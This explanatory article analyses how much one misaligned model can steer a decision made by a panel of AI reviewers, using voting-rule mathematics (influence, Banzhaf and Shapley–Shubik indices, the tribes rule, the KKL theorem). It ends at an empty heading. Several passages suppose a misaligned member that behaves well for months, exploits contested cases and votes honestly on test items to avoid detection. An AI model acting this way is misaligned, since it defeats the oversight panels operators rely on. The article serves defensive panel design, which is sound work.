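# How much one misaligned model can steer a decision made by many models

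## Groups of models and the one that may be misaligned

A panel of AI models is a group of models whose separate outputs are combined into one result by a fixed rule. The members may vote on whether a proposed action is safe, score an answer, or jointly produce a text. Operators build panels mainly because large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) make mistakes, and a group can outvote a member that has made one. A panel may also protect against a worse problem, a misaligned member, which uses its output to bring about an outcome the operators do not want. The operators may not know which member is misaligned, or whether any is. However capable that member is, it controls only one of the outputs, and its influence on the result depends on the rule that combines them.

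The mathematics of the problem predates AI. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet studied how a majority of fallible voters arrives at the right decision. Since the 1980s, researchers have treated voting rules as Boolean functions, whose inputs and output each take one of two values (Mossel, 2020, *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*). Voting theorists have separately developed indices of a voter's power.

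### Votes, scores and probabilities

The simplest collective decision is a yes/no vote. GenLayer, a blockchain project, uses one for transactions that depend on language models or on data from the web. One validator, the leader, runs the transaction and proposes a result. The other validators, which run a variety of AI models, process the same transaction independently and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal later. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result. Anyone can then appeal, which brings in a new, larger set of validators.

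Panels also judge content. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests chat systems with its AILuminate benchmark, which uses an ensemble of safety evaluation models to assess responses to prompts across twelve categories of hazard. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Pinterest in which three LLMs decided by majority vote whether a post broke the platform's rules. In this internal evaluation, the majority vote caught more violations than a typical single model, raised fewer false alarms, and closed most of the gap between a single model and a single human reviewer. The pipeline that produces the company's daily figures, however, labels posts with one LLM.

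Operators who want a grade instead of a verdict combine scores. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google benchmarks for factual accuracy. In one of them, a model writes a long answer to a request about a document, and two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support. A judge's score for the model is the percentage of answers that the judge passes. The benchmark averages the two scores, then subtracts points for answers that dodge the request. It uses two judges because models tend to favour their own outputs, which could affect the results here because both judges are also ranked on the leaderboard.

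A model that changes its vote in a group decision either flips the result or has no effect, whereas a judge that raises its score by ten points in an average of two always raises the result by five.

A group can also write the answer. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so for any prompt the model defines a distribution over everything it might write. An operator can combine the distributions of several models and draw one output from the combination. The crudest method is to pick a model at random and return whatever it produces. If one model in five is misaligned, a fifth of the outputs come from it.

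Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a more careful method, which favours outputs that several models would have produced with similar probability and returns nothing when it finds none. The method is still experimental, and they ran it on synthetic distributions and image generation. They combine probabilities instead of having reviewers vote on the finished output because inspection cannot find every harm. For example, an ordinary picture of a horse in a meadow can contain a hidden credit card number that nobody could prove is there by looking at the picture. But the model that hid the number gives that picture a much higher probability than the other models do.

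### The rule that combines the votes

An aggregation rule is a function f that takes the n members' votes, scores or probabilities and returns one result. The operators fix f before the members see the case. Two examples are simple majority and the dictator rule, which copies the vote of one particular member.

A member is pivotal if its vote, given all the other votes, decides the result. When three reviewers decide by simple majority, each one is pivotal only when the other two disagree. Because this varies from case to case, a member's influence is the probability that it is pivotal, under a stated assumption about how the others vote.

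A voting rule is monotone if changing a vote from no to yes never turns an approval into a rejection. A well-meaning operator can break this property by rejecting any action that all the reviewers approve, in case they may be colluding. The last yes vote then turns an approval into a rejection. Monotone rules also make the misaligned member easier to analyse. If it aims for approval, voting yes is never worse for it than voting no, whatever the others do, so it gains nothing from guessing their votes. Under the operator's rule it would have to guess, because a yes vote helps it only if someone else votes no.

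A rule is balanced if yes and no are equally likely when every member votes by tossing a fair coin. The coin tosses give every combination of votes equal weight, which shows whether the rule itself favors one answer; they don't describe how reviewers actually vote. With nine members there are 512 combinations, and simple majority gives yes in 256 and no in 256. Even-sized groups usually favor one answer because a tie has to count as either yes or no. For example, the safety panel in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) has six reviewers and flags an item when at least four vote "unsafe", which happens in only 22 of the 64 combinations.

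Balance matters in comparing rules because it excludes the rule that rejects everything, which is monotone and gives a misaligned member no influence but is useless. But monotonicity and balance together do not make a rule safe, since the dictator rule has both properties and lets one member make the whole decision.

Most rules used in practice set a quota, the number of votes needed for a given result. *The Star Chamber* describes Mozilla.ai's code-review tool, which applies several quotas to the same votes. It sends code to Claude, GPT and Gemini, none of which sees the others' reviews, and groups the problems they report by how many models reported them, with those reported by all three at the top. A misaligned model could keep a flaw out of the top group by not reporting it, but the flaw would still be listed if either of the other models reported it.

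Some groups may also abstain, either by giving no answer or by passing the case to someone else. When GenLayer's validators reach no consensus, the network may mark the transaction "Undetermined" or hand it to a new leader. Abstention is a third possible result of the function f, and a misaligned member that cannot get the result it wants may still benefit from it.

### What the misaligned member may do

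The misaligned member can cast any vote, give any score, or assign any probabilities. It may know f, understand the case better than the honest members do, and behave well for months before it uses its vote against the operators. It cannot change f, vote twice, alter what another member submits, or see the other votes before it casts its own. The theory assumes these limits, but a real system also has to enforce them. GenLayer, for example, encrypts votes so that members can't see one another's before voting. If members read one another's arguments before voting, a misaligned member can also influence how the honest members vote, which gives it more power than its own vote does.

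Papers in this literature often make the pessimistic assumption that the member can do anything its role in the group allows. *RoPoLL* (2026), which looks for ways to combine LLM judges' scores that stay accurate when some judges fail, lets the failures be arbitrary and possibly adversarial. Kalai and colleagues likewise assume that some number of the models are safe, without saying which, and that the rest may be safe, unreliable or hostile. They compare this to replicated servers, where engineers plan for some machines to fail without knowing in advance which ones. A guarantee proved under the pessimistic assumption holds regardless of why the member went wrong or whether anyone can detect it, but it overstates the damage from a member that is merely confused.

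*RoPoLL* requires that fewer than half of the judges be corrupted, because a corrupted majority could imitate any pattern of scores and leave nothing in the data from which to recover the right answer. This is one reason to distinguish between a model and a seat. Cursor's *building bugbot* describes an early version of a code-review tool that ran several bug-finding passes in parallel, each with the code changes in a different order, and combined them by majority vote. If the same model makes every pass, voting can smooth out its random slips, but a misaligned model would hold every seat. Several seats that act together form a coalition, whether they are held by copies of one model or by different models that collude. Here, "one misaligned member" means one seat unless a coalition is explicitly being discussed.

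An honest member tries to vote correctly and succeeds with probability p, called its competence.

### Nine reviewers

Suppose nine reviewers vote yes or no on proposed actions, all at the same moment, and five votes decide. Each reviewer is correct with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. If all nine are honest, the majority is correct about 90% of the time. This improvement over a single reviewer illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem. In Mossel's version, if every voter is independently right with the same probability above one half, a larger odd-sized group is always more accurate than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. GenLayer's documentation cites the theorem as the reason for having many validators.

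A competence of 0.7 is realistic for hard judgements. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Measured against the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

The example's weak point is its assumption that the models err independently. Kohli calculated that a panel with these error rates would have been right about 94% of the time if its members' errors had been independent. (With three possible labels, wrong votes can split, which helps the majority.) The actual panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a milder version of this problem, with ten judges providing about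 as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The 90% is therefore what nine such reviewers could achieve under ideal conditions, and a real panel will probably fall well short of it. The idealised panel is still the right starting point because any loss that follows from adding a misaligned member can be attributed to that member.

If one of the nine reviewers is misaligned, its vote decides the result only when the eight honest reviewers split four to four, which happens in about 14% of cases.

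If the misaligned member knows the right answer and always votes against it, the majority's accuracy falls from about 90% to about 81%. The member's vote decides about 14% of cases, but the loss is smaller than 14 points because an honest reviewer in its place would also have got some of those cases wrong. The loss also depends on the member's goal. A member that votes honestly on 999 cases and dishonestly on one barely changes the average, but that one may be the case that the operators set up the panel to catch.

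The operators can't tell from either number whether the misaligned reviewer can force an outcome or only block one. Under simple majority it can do neither alone, since it always needs four honest reviewers on its side. If approval requires all nine votes, it can block every action, but it can get an action approved only if all eight honest reviewers also vote yes. If one yes is enough, it can get any action approved but can't block one that an honest reviewer supports. On a panel that reviews payments, a misaligned reviewer that can only block can delay payments, while one that can force approval can send money to a thief.

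## Measuring how often one member decides the result

In the panel of nine, one reviewer's vote decides about 14% of cases. The same calculation works for any voting rule. The votes form a list x of n zeros and ones, with 1 for yes, and f(x) is the result. Member i is pivotal at x if changing its vote alone changes f(x), and its influence is the probability that it is pivotal. That probability depends on how the members tend to vote, so a figure for influence means little without the distribution of votes used to calculate it.

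Whether i is pivotal depends only on the other members' votes. Influence therefore measures a member's opportunity to decide the result, which a misaligned member has whether or not it uses it. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) also relates influence to the number of results open to a member. A member can choose between two results when it is pivotal and has only one otherwise, so the expected number is one plus its influence. For a reviewer on the panel of nine, that is about 1.14.

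### Coin-flip votes

If every member votes by tossing a fair coin, a member's influence is the share of combinations of the other votes in which that member decides the result. Under simple majority, 70 of the 256 combinations of the other eight votes are four–four splits, so each reviewer has an influence of 70/256, or about 0.27. If approval requires all nine votes, a reviewer decides the result only when the other eight all vote yes, so the influence is 1/256, or about 0.004.

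Members' influences need not add up to one. *Influence and Stability*, a set of lecture notes (Bun, 2022), gives the total for several rules. A dictator's rule has a total of 1. The parity rule, which approves when the number of yes votes is odd, has a total of n for n members, because changing any vote changes the result. Simple majority has a total of roughly 0.8√n, the largest that any monotone rule can have. Some balanced rules give each member less influence than majority does, although none can reduce every member's influence to zero.

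Voting theorists call the coin-flip measure the Banzhaf index, or the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, but it attracted attention only after John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and James Coleman in 1971 (Petróczy and Csató, 2023, *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*). Coleman also devised separate indices for the power to block a decision and the power to bring one about. Some authors rescale the Banzhaf index so that the members' values sum to one, but the rescaled figure is no longer a probability.

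The index is most useful when members have unequal weights, because weight is a poor guide to power. Suppose four models have 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes, and a yes decision needs four of the seven votes. The heaviest model is pivotal unless the other three all agree. If they all vote no, its three votes aren't enough, and if they all vote yes, they already have four. It is therefore pivotal in six of the eight combinations of the others' votes, which gives it an influence of 0.75. Each of the other models is pivotal in two combinations, when the heaviest model votes yes and the remaining two vote no, or when the heaviest votes no and the remaining two vote yes. Each has an influence of 0.25, so the model with two votes has no more power than a model with one. The rule is equivalent to giving all four models one vote each and letting the heaviest break ties.

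Harder, Jantsch and colleagues (2023), in *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions*, prove that under a weighted quota a member with more weight never has less influence than a member with less weight. But two members with different weights can have equal influence, and a member with positive weight can have none. Petróczy and Csató cite a 1976 finding that Luxembourg had a vote but no power in the Council of Ministers of the European Union's predecessor. They also show that members' power depends on the quota. If two voters have weights of 2 and 4, a quota of 3 makes the heavier one a dictator, while a quota of 5 requires both and gives them equal power.

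### Votes that are usually right

*Voting in the European Union*, which examines a voting system based on Penrose's work, warns that the Banzhaf index measures only potential power, because some coalitions are more likely than others in practice.

For honest reviewers, a better starting point than coin flips is to assume that each votes correctly with probability p, independently of the others. A 1 now stands for a correct vote instead of a yes. Under simple majority of nine, one member decides the result when the other eight split evenly, which has probability 70p⁴(1−p)⁴, or 0.136 when p is 0.7. Influence falls as the reviewers improve, because more accurate reviewers are less likely to split evenly.

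This recoding works neatly only for rules that treat yes and no alike. If approval requires all nine votes and p is 0.7, a reviewer's influence is about 0.058 on actions that deserve approval and 0.00007 on actions that deserve rejection. A misaligned reviewer is therefore hundreds of times more likely to be able to block a good action than to push a bad one through, and a single average would hide this difference.

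### Averaging over all values of p

An operator who doesn't know how the members will vote can average over the possibilities. The Shapley–Shubik index does this. Its original definition imagines the members lining up in random order and voting yes one after another. A member's index is the probability that its vote is the one that first secures approval. Guillermo Owen later showed that this equals the member's influence averaged over all p from 0 to 1, where p is the chance that each of the others votes yes, a result that Kalai and Lifshitz (2025) restate in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*:

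ψᵢ(f) = ∫₀¹ Iᵢᵖ(f) dp

Here ψᵢ is the Shapley–Shubik index of member i, and Iᵢᵖ is its influence when the others vote yes with probability p. To see why the two definitions agree, let each member arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1 and vote yes on arrival. When a member arrives at moment p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p, independently, so the chance that its vote secures approval is its influence at p. The arrival times put the members in random order, so averaging this chance over p gives both the integral and the Shapley–Shubik index. Under any monotone rule that approves a unanimous yes and rejects a unanimous no, exactly one member's vote secures approval in each order, so the indices sum to one. On the panel of nine, each reviewer has an index of 1/9. On the weighted panel, the heaviest model has 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each. *Boolean PCSPs through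 the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026), a paper about constraint problems in computer science, defines the Shapley value as influence under one particular distribution of inputs.

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices make different assumptions about voters, which Philip Straffin identified in 1977 and Petróczy and Csató explain. If each voter's probability of voting yes is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the chance of being pivotal is the Banzhaf index. If all voters share one probability, which varies from proposal to proposal, that chance is the Shapley–Shubik index. Some proposals then appeal to everyone, some to nobody, and some are controversial. Petróczy and Csató prefer this second assumption for the EU Council, because a bill that some governments support is more likely to win over others too. It also suits AI panels better than the first, since the members all look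 at the same case. But the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that every value of the shared probability is equally common, which nothing guarantees and which is certainly false for a panel that reviews mostly routine actions.

### What one wrong vote costs

Influence leads directly to a formula for the damage. Suppose the votes are independent and the rule is monotone. Let a be the probability that the panel is right when member i votes correctly, and b the probability that it is right when i votes wrongly. The result differs between the two situations only when i is pivotal, so a − b is i's influence, I. An honest member is right with probability p, which makes the panel's accuracy

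pa + (1 − p)b = b + pI.

If member i is always wrong, the accuracy is b, so making an honest member always wrong lowers accuracy by pI. For the nine reviewers, the loss is 0.7 × 0.136, or about 0.095, which accounts for the fall from about 90% to about 81%.

| Competence p | Influence of each reviewer | Accuracy, all nine honest | Accuracy, one always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.273 | 0.500 | 0.363 |
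| 0.6 | 0.232 | 0.733 | 0.594 |
| 0.7 | 0.136 | 0.901 | 0.806 |
| 0.8 | 0.046 | 0.980 | 0.944 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.999 | 0.995 |

The loss is greatest when p is about 0.56, where it reaches 14.5 percentage points. Raising the competence of the other members is a strong defence. When p is 0.9, the always-wrong member lowers the panel's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the weighted panel, the loss also depends on which model is always wrong. With p at 0.7, the panel is right 78.4% of the time if all four models are honest. This falls to 63.7% if one of the three lighter models is always wrong, and to 34.3% if the heaviest model is always wrong.

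The formula also covers members that are wrong only some of the time. A member that is right with probability q instead of p lowers the panel's accuracy by (p − q)I. On the panel of nine, a broken reviewer that votes at random lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, less than a third of the drop caused by one that is deliberately wrong.

A member that always votes yes also lowers the panel's accuracy by 2.7 points on average if half of the actions deserve approval, but all of the harm comes from wrong approvals. The panel wrongly approves 19.4% of bad actions instead of 9.9%, and wrongly rejects 5.8% of good actions instead of 9.9%. An operator who tracked only overall accuracy could easily mistake this member for a slightly weak one.

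### Low influence and certain control

A low average influence can hide complete control over some cases. Suppose the eight honest reviewers agree on 99 of every 100 cases and split four–four on the hundredth. The ninth reviewer's influence is only 0.01, yet it decides every contested case. This pattern is plausible for language models, because a model with little randomness in its settings tends to cast the same vote whenever it sees the same input, so the honest votes on a given case may be practically fixed. The misaligned member then controls some cases completely and others not at all, and its influence is the proportion it controls. If it can recognise the contested cases, or create them by proposing the actions itself, its average influence is a poor measure of the damage it can do.

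Kalai and Lifshitz give an example in which the two indices differ widely for such a member. In a two-candidate election with n voters, the majority wins unless the margin is smaller than n^(2/3), in which case the first voter, whom they call the judge, decides alone. With 1,000 voters, the judge decides when the margin is below 100. If every vote is a coin flip, the margin is nearly always that small, so the judge's Banzhaf index is close to 1. The Shapley–Shubik index averages over all values of p, and only values between about 0.45 and 0.55 usually produce margins that small, so the judge's index is about 0.1. If every voter is right with probability 0.7, the expected margin is 400 and the judge almost never decides the result.

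All three figures describe the same rule, under which the judge decides every close election. An AI panel works similarly if it refers its close calls to one trusted model. The rule still keeps Condorcet's guarantee that large groups become reliably accurate. Gil Kalai had earlier proved that balanced, monotone rules have this property exactly when the largest Shapley–Shubik index shrinks to zero as the group grows, and under this rule it does. So an operator worried about a few dangerous cases, such as payments above a certain size, needs to measure a model's influence on those cases rather than rely on good overall accuracy.

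### Influence and effect

When votes are correlated, a member's vote can be a good predictor of the result even if changing that vote would rarely change the result. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) therefore distinguishes a member's influence from its effect. The effect is the probability of a yes result given that the member votes yes, minus the probability of a yes result given that it votes no. If the votes are independent and the rule is monotone, the effect equals the influence.

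Their starkest example is an election in which everyone always votes the same way. With three or more voters and simple majority, no single voter can ever change the result, so every influence is 0. But each vote predicts the result perfectly, so every effect is 1. A voter whose vote never changes the result can still have a large effect by always backing the candidate who leads in the polls, and a voter who always backs the underdog has a negative effect. In other cases, the effect is closer to what most people would mean by "influence". An observer who persuades the committee but has no vote has a large effect and no influence in the technical sense.

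The gap between influence and effect matters even on the idealised panel of nine, whose members err independently. If half of the proposed actions deserve approval, the honest reviewers' votes are correlated because they all track the right answer. An honest reviewer then has an influence of 0.136 but an effect of about 0.44. A reviewer that always votes wrongly has the same influence but an effect of about −0.61, because the panel usually overrules it. This reviewer lowers the panel's accuracy by 9.5 points, yet it would appear powerless if power were measured by how often a member's vote matched the result.

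The harm formula also fails when errors are correlated. In general, the harm from making a member always wrong is the probability that it is pivotal and would otherwise have voted correctly. This equals pI only when errors are independent, though it can never exceed the member's influence. Kohli estimated that nine LLM judges carried the information of 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on three datasets, so the 0.136 calculated for nine independent reviewers could be far too high or too low for a real panel. The misaligned member is rarely pivotal if the honest members make the same mistakes, because they then seldom split evenly, but it is pivotal every time if they divide into two opposed blocs of four.

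### Exact calculation for large panels

For a panel of nine, a computer can try every combination of the other members' votes. A panel of 20 has about half a million such combinations, which is still easy, but a panel of 50 has more than 500 trillion. Harder and colleagues note that computing influence for Boolean functions in general is #P-complete, which makes a fast method for every rule unlikely. Computing influence under weighted quotas is also hard in principle, but *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) presents exact algorithms that are practical when the weights are modest whole numbers.

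*Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) solves a related problem for panels of classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Each classifier votes for one label, the label with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. The paper's ENPOWER algorithms calculate how much each classifier contributes to the panel's accuracy on test items whose correct labels are known.

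For each test item, ENPOWER holds the votes fixed and scores every smaller panel formed by leaving members out. A panel scores 1 if it picks the right label, 0 if it picks a wrong one, and 1/k if the right label is one of k labels tied for first place. A classifier's Banzhaf value is the average change in the score when it joins, over all combinations of the other members. Its Shapley value is the average change when it joins if the members join in random order. ENPOWER then averages both values over the test items.

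With two labels, adding a vote to a panel that already has members changes the score only if it makes or breaks a tie. Members who voted alike are also interchangeable, so the algorithm can count the relevant smaller panels without listing them. If c of the n members voted correctly and w voted wrongly, the Banzhaf values are

(C(n, w) + 1) / 2ⁿ for a correct member, and −(C(n, c) − 1) / 2ⁿ for a wrong one,

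where C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w members out of n. When nine reviewers are right by five votes to four, each correct reviewer gets 0.248 and each wrong one −0.244. When they are right by seven to two, the values are 0.072 and −0.068, even though no single reviewer could have reversed that result by changing its vote. ENPOWER's values therefore measure what a member's vote added, given how it voted, whereas influence measures what the member could have changed. The distinction is useful on a panel with equal votes, where an index that ranges over all possible votes gives every member the same value and cannot tell a good classifier from a bad one.

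With two labels, computing either index takes time proportional to the number of test items times the number of classifiers. With more labels, the smaller panels are harder to count because several wrong labels can tie. Sarpe and colleagues encode the counts as coefficients of a polynomial, where the variable's exponent gives the number of wrong labels that share the lead. For n classifiers, ℓ labels, D test items and U distinct patterns of vote totals, computing the Banzhaf values takes time of order Unℓ² + Dn, and computing the Shapley values takes time of order Un³ℓ + Dn. The Shapley values take longer because the algorithm must also track the size of each smaller panel.

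In tests on six public datasets, with panels of 30, 50 and 150 classifiers, ENPOWER finished every two-label calculation in under a second. On the largest datasets, methods based on random sampling took up to hundreds or thousands of seconds. Computing the multi-label Shapley values was slow for the panel of 150 on the largest dataset. Sarpe and colleagues also used the values to choose which classifiers to keep. On one dataset with a mixed panel, the classifiers that ENPOWER ranked highest matched or beat every alternative selection, however many were kept. In another test, ENPOWER did no better than ranking classifiers by their own accuracy.

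ENPOWER was applied to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by treating 22 wordings of the prompt as 22 voters. On three image datasets, panels selected with ENPOWER were at least as accurate as those selected by individual accuracy, and the best ones used at most 17 of the 22 wordings. The method requires each member to vote for a single label and gives all votes equal weight.

An operator could use ENPOWER to find a member that regularly steers the panel towards wrong answers, because that member's values would be low or negative. But a misaligned member that votes honestly on the test items gets the same values as an honest member.

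### Estimating influence from logged decisions

An operator with a record of a panel's votes can measure influence without assuming anything about competence or independence. For each logged case, the operator changes member i's vote, reapplies the rule, and notes whether the result changes. The proportion of cases in which it does estimates i's influence on that mix of cases. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, but where they are known, the operator can also count how often i was both pivotal and correct, which estimates the accuracy the panel would lose if i were always wrong. The same log is enough to compute the effect, which Mossel gives as the covariance between the member's vote and the result, divided by the product of the proportions of the member's votes that are yes and no. All this requires members to vote without seeing one another's votes or arguments, because otherwise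 changing one vote might have changed others.

The log has to be fairly long. *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games* (2018) gives a formula for the number of random samples needed to estimate a Banzhaf index to a given precision. By that formula, estimating an influence near 0.136 to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 2,700 logged cases. Rare control is harder to rule out. A member that was never pivotal in 1,000 representative cases could still be pivotal in as many as 0.3% of all cases, and those could be the cases that matter.

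Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, tested the classic indices against records of 499,009 real votes on 6,517 proposals. The records came from an online platform run by Germany's Pirate Party, where members could delegate their votes to others and a few people came to cast more than a hundred votes each. For every voter and proposal, the researchers checked whether the voter's weight was enough to decide the result (potential power) and whether it had reversed the result (exercised power).

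Both the Banzhaf and the Shapley–Shubik index underestimated potential power. Voters approved about 70% of proposals on average, close to the two-thirds typically needed to pass, so heavily weighted voters could decide the result more often than the indices predicted. A modified Shapley–Shubik index made the best predictions. It still gives all voters the same p on each proposal, but draws p from the approval rates in the log instead of treating all values as equally likely. Its squared error was 0.63, against 0.90 for the ordinary Shapley–Shubik index and 1.32 for Banzhaf. An operator can adapt the index to an AI panel by drawing p from the panel's own logged approval rates.

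Powerful voters reversed the result in only about a third of the cases where they could have. Kling and colleagues still focused on potential power, because voters who hold back now may use their power later. This reasoning applies more strongly to a misaligned model, which may hold back on purpose.

If the log is too short to count deciding votes directly, an operator can fit a statistical model to it first. Lee, Katz and colleagues did this in *Sensitivity of collective outcomes identifies pivotal components* (2019) for the nine justices of the US Supreme Court, using 909 votes from 1994 to 2005. They built the simplest model that reproduced how often each pair of justices agreed, then made one justice slightly more likely to copy another and calculated how the sizes of the majorities would change. In the model, the court was most sensitive to changes in Clarence Thomas, Stephen Breyer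 and William Rehnquist, rather than in Anthony Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor, whom commentators usually treated as the swing votes. An operator using this method would need to calculate how often the panel's decision changes instead, because the size of a majority can change without changing the verdict.

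## Which yes/no rules leave each member the least influence

If nine reviewers vote by coin flip, simple majority gives each an influence of 0.273. An operator can lower this figure by combining the same nine votes differently. But every balanced rule gives at least one member a certain minimum influence, and some of the rules that come closest to this minimum protect poorly against a model that fills several seats.

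### From one dictator to many tribes

The dictator rule is the worst because it gives one member an influence of 1. Simple majority gives each of n members an influence of about √(2/(πn)), so halving that influence requires four times as many members.

The operator could also use a majority of majorities, dividing the nine reviewers into three groups of three. Each group decides by majority, and the majority of the groups decides the result. A reviewer is pivotal only if the other two in its group disagree with each other and the other two groups also disagree. Each disagreement has probability 1/2, so the reviewer's influence is 0.25.

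Grouping members once reduces each member's influence only modestly, even on a large panel. With √n groups of √n members, the influence is about 0.64/√n, compared with 0.80/√n under simple majority. Repeated grouping reduces it further. In the recursive majority that Mossel defines, groups combine into larger groups, which combine again. If every group has three parts, each new level triples the membership and halves each member's influence. With 729 members in six levels, each has an influence of 1/64, or about 0.016, roughly half that under simple majority.

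The tribes rule, which Michael Ben-Or and Nati Linial devised in the 1980s, reduces each member's influence further. It also divides the members into groups, called tribes, but the result is yes if any tribe votes yes unanimously. With three tribes of three, a reviewer is pivotal when its two fellow tribe members vote yes (probability 1/4) and neither of the other tribes is unanimous for yes (probability 49/64). Its influence is therefore 0.191.

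The comparison is biased toward the tribes rule because, with nine members, the rule gives a yes only 33% of the time, which is far from balanced. Fifteen members allow a fairer comparison, since five tribes of three give a yes 49% of the time.

| Rule | Influence, 9 members | Influence, 15 members | Order of influence on large panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator (the dictator's own influence) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
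| Simple majority | 0.273 | 0.209 | 1/√n |
| Majority of majorities, groups of three | 0.250 | 0.188 | 1/√n |
| Tribes | 0.191 | 0.147 | (log n)/n |

The advantage of tribes over simple majority grows with the size of the panel. If 616 members form 88 tribes of seven, the rule is almost exactly balanced and each member has an influence of 0.008, about a quarter of what simple majority would give. Tribes must be large enough that any one of them is rarely unanimous, but small enough that at least one is unanimous about half the time. *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions I* (Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai, 2024) gives the right size for a panel of n members as roughly log n − log log n, with logarithms to base 2.

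This ranking depends on the assumption that the other reviewers vote by coin flip. If they are instead right 70% of the time, a member of the panel of nine has an influence of 0.136 under simple majority and 0.142 under a majority of majorities, so grouping slightly increases each member's influence. Under tribes, the influence is 0.085 for actions that deserve rejection but 0.212 for actions that deserve approval. Tribes also produces more wrong decisions than simple majority.

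### The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem

If a rule is balanced, the members' influences under coin-flip votes add up to at least 1. At least one of the n members must therefore have an influence of 1/n or more, which is about 0.111 on a panel of nine. The dictator rule has a total of exactly 1, but gives all of it to one member. The bound on the total does not by itself rule out a balanced rule that divides the same total equally.

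In 1988 Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nati Linial proved that no rule can do this on a large panel. As Bourgain and colleagues state the theorem, there is a fixed constant c > 0 such that, if a rule gives a yes with probability t, some member has an influence of at least

c · t(1 − t) · (log n)/n.

For a balanced rule, t(1 − t) is 1/4, so some member has influence at least of order (log n)/n. The theorem covers every rule, monotone or not. The largest influence in the tribes rule is of this order, so no balanced rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

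The theorem is little use for a panel of nine. Przybyłowski (2024), in *KKL Theorem for the Influence of a Set of Variables*, proves a version with an explicit constant: the maximal influence under a balanced rule is at least (ln n)/(10n). For nine members that is 0.024, well below the 0.111 (1/n) that follows from simple averaging. With this constant, the theorem beats 1/n only when ln n exceeds 10, which takes more than 22,000 members. The theorem is mainly useful to an operator for showing that no balanced rule can bring everyone's influence down to an equal share by making the panel bigger.

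### Why the minimum is higher than an equal share

The proof breaks a rule down into simple parts. Write +1 for yes and −1 for no, both for votes and for results. For any set S of members, multiply their votes together. The product is +1 if an even number of them voted no, and −1 otherwise. Every voting rule is a weighted sum of such products, and there is only one way to write it. For simple majority with three members, the sum is

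f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For example, if the first two members vote yes and the third votes no, this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which is a yes. Mathematicians call the multipliers Fourier coefficients. A set's Fourier weight is the square of its coefficient, so each of the four sets here has weight 1/4.

The weights always add up to 1 (Parseval's identity). The empty set's coefficient is the average result, so its weight is zero if the rule is balanced. A member's influence is the total weight of the sets that contain it. In the example, the first member belongs to two of the four sets, so its influence is 1/2. Direct counting gives the same answer, since the other two members disagree half the time.

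The sum of all members' influences counts each set's weight once for every member in the set, so it equals the average set size, weighted by Fourier weight. Under a balanced rule, all the weight is on sets with at least one member, so the total is at least 1, which gives the minimum of 1/n when averaged over n members. The proof improves on this minimum by considering two cases, which Cherniavsky and Rudra (2005) set out in *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions*, their notes on a lecture by Linial.

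A set is large if it has at least (log n)/10 members, with the logarithm to base 2. If large sets carry at least a tenth of the weight, the total influence is at least (log n)/100. Some member then has influence at least (log n)/(100n), which is of the required order.

Otherwise, more than nine-tenths of the weight is on small sets. For each member i, define a function gᵢ that is 0 when i is not pivotal and +1 or −1 when it is. The weights of gᵢ are f's weights on the sets containing i, and they add up to i's influence, Iᵢ. If Iᵢ is tiny, gᵢ is zero for all but a small fraction of the combinations of votes. Products of only a few votes vary too gradually to produce such isolated nonzero values, so most of the weight of gᵢ must be on larger sets.

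The Bonami–Beckner inequality, also called the hypercontractive inequality, makes this precise. If we halve each weight of gᵢ once for every member of its set, so that a set of five keeps 1/32 of its weight, the remaining weights total at most Iᵢ^(4/3). For a member with an influence of 0.001, that is at most 0.0001, a tenth of the original total.

But small sets lose relatively little in the halving. Each has fewer than (log n)/10 members, so it keeps at least n^(−1/10) of its weight. Adding up over all members gives

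0.9 · n^(−1/10) ≤ I₁^(4/3) + I₂^(4/3) + … + Iₙ^(4/3).

At least one of the n terms on the right must be 0.9 · n^(−11/10) or more, so some member has an influence of order n^(−0.825) or more. On large panels this is far more than (log n)/n, so a rule made up mostly of small sets gives some member more influence than tribes does. A rule with enough weight on large sets has a high total influence to divide among the members.

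Mossel gives a shorter derivation from an inequality of Michel Talagrand's. The inequality bounds the variance of a 0-or-1 result by ten times the sum of Iᵢ/(1 + ln(1/Iᵢ)) over all members. If every influence were 1/n, this bound would be 10/(1 + ln n), which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. A balanced rule has variance 1/4, so on a large enough panel the influences cannot all be as small as 1/n.

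### Choosing one member by lot

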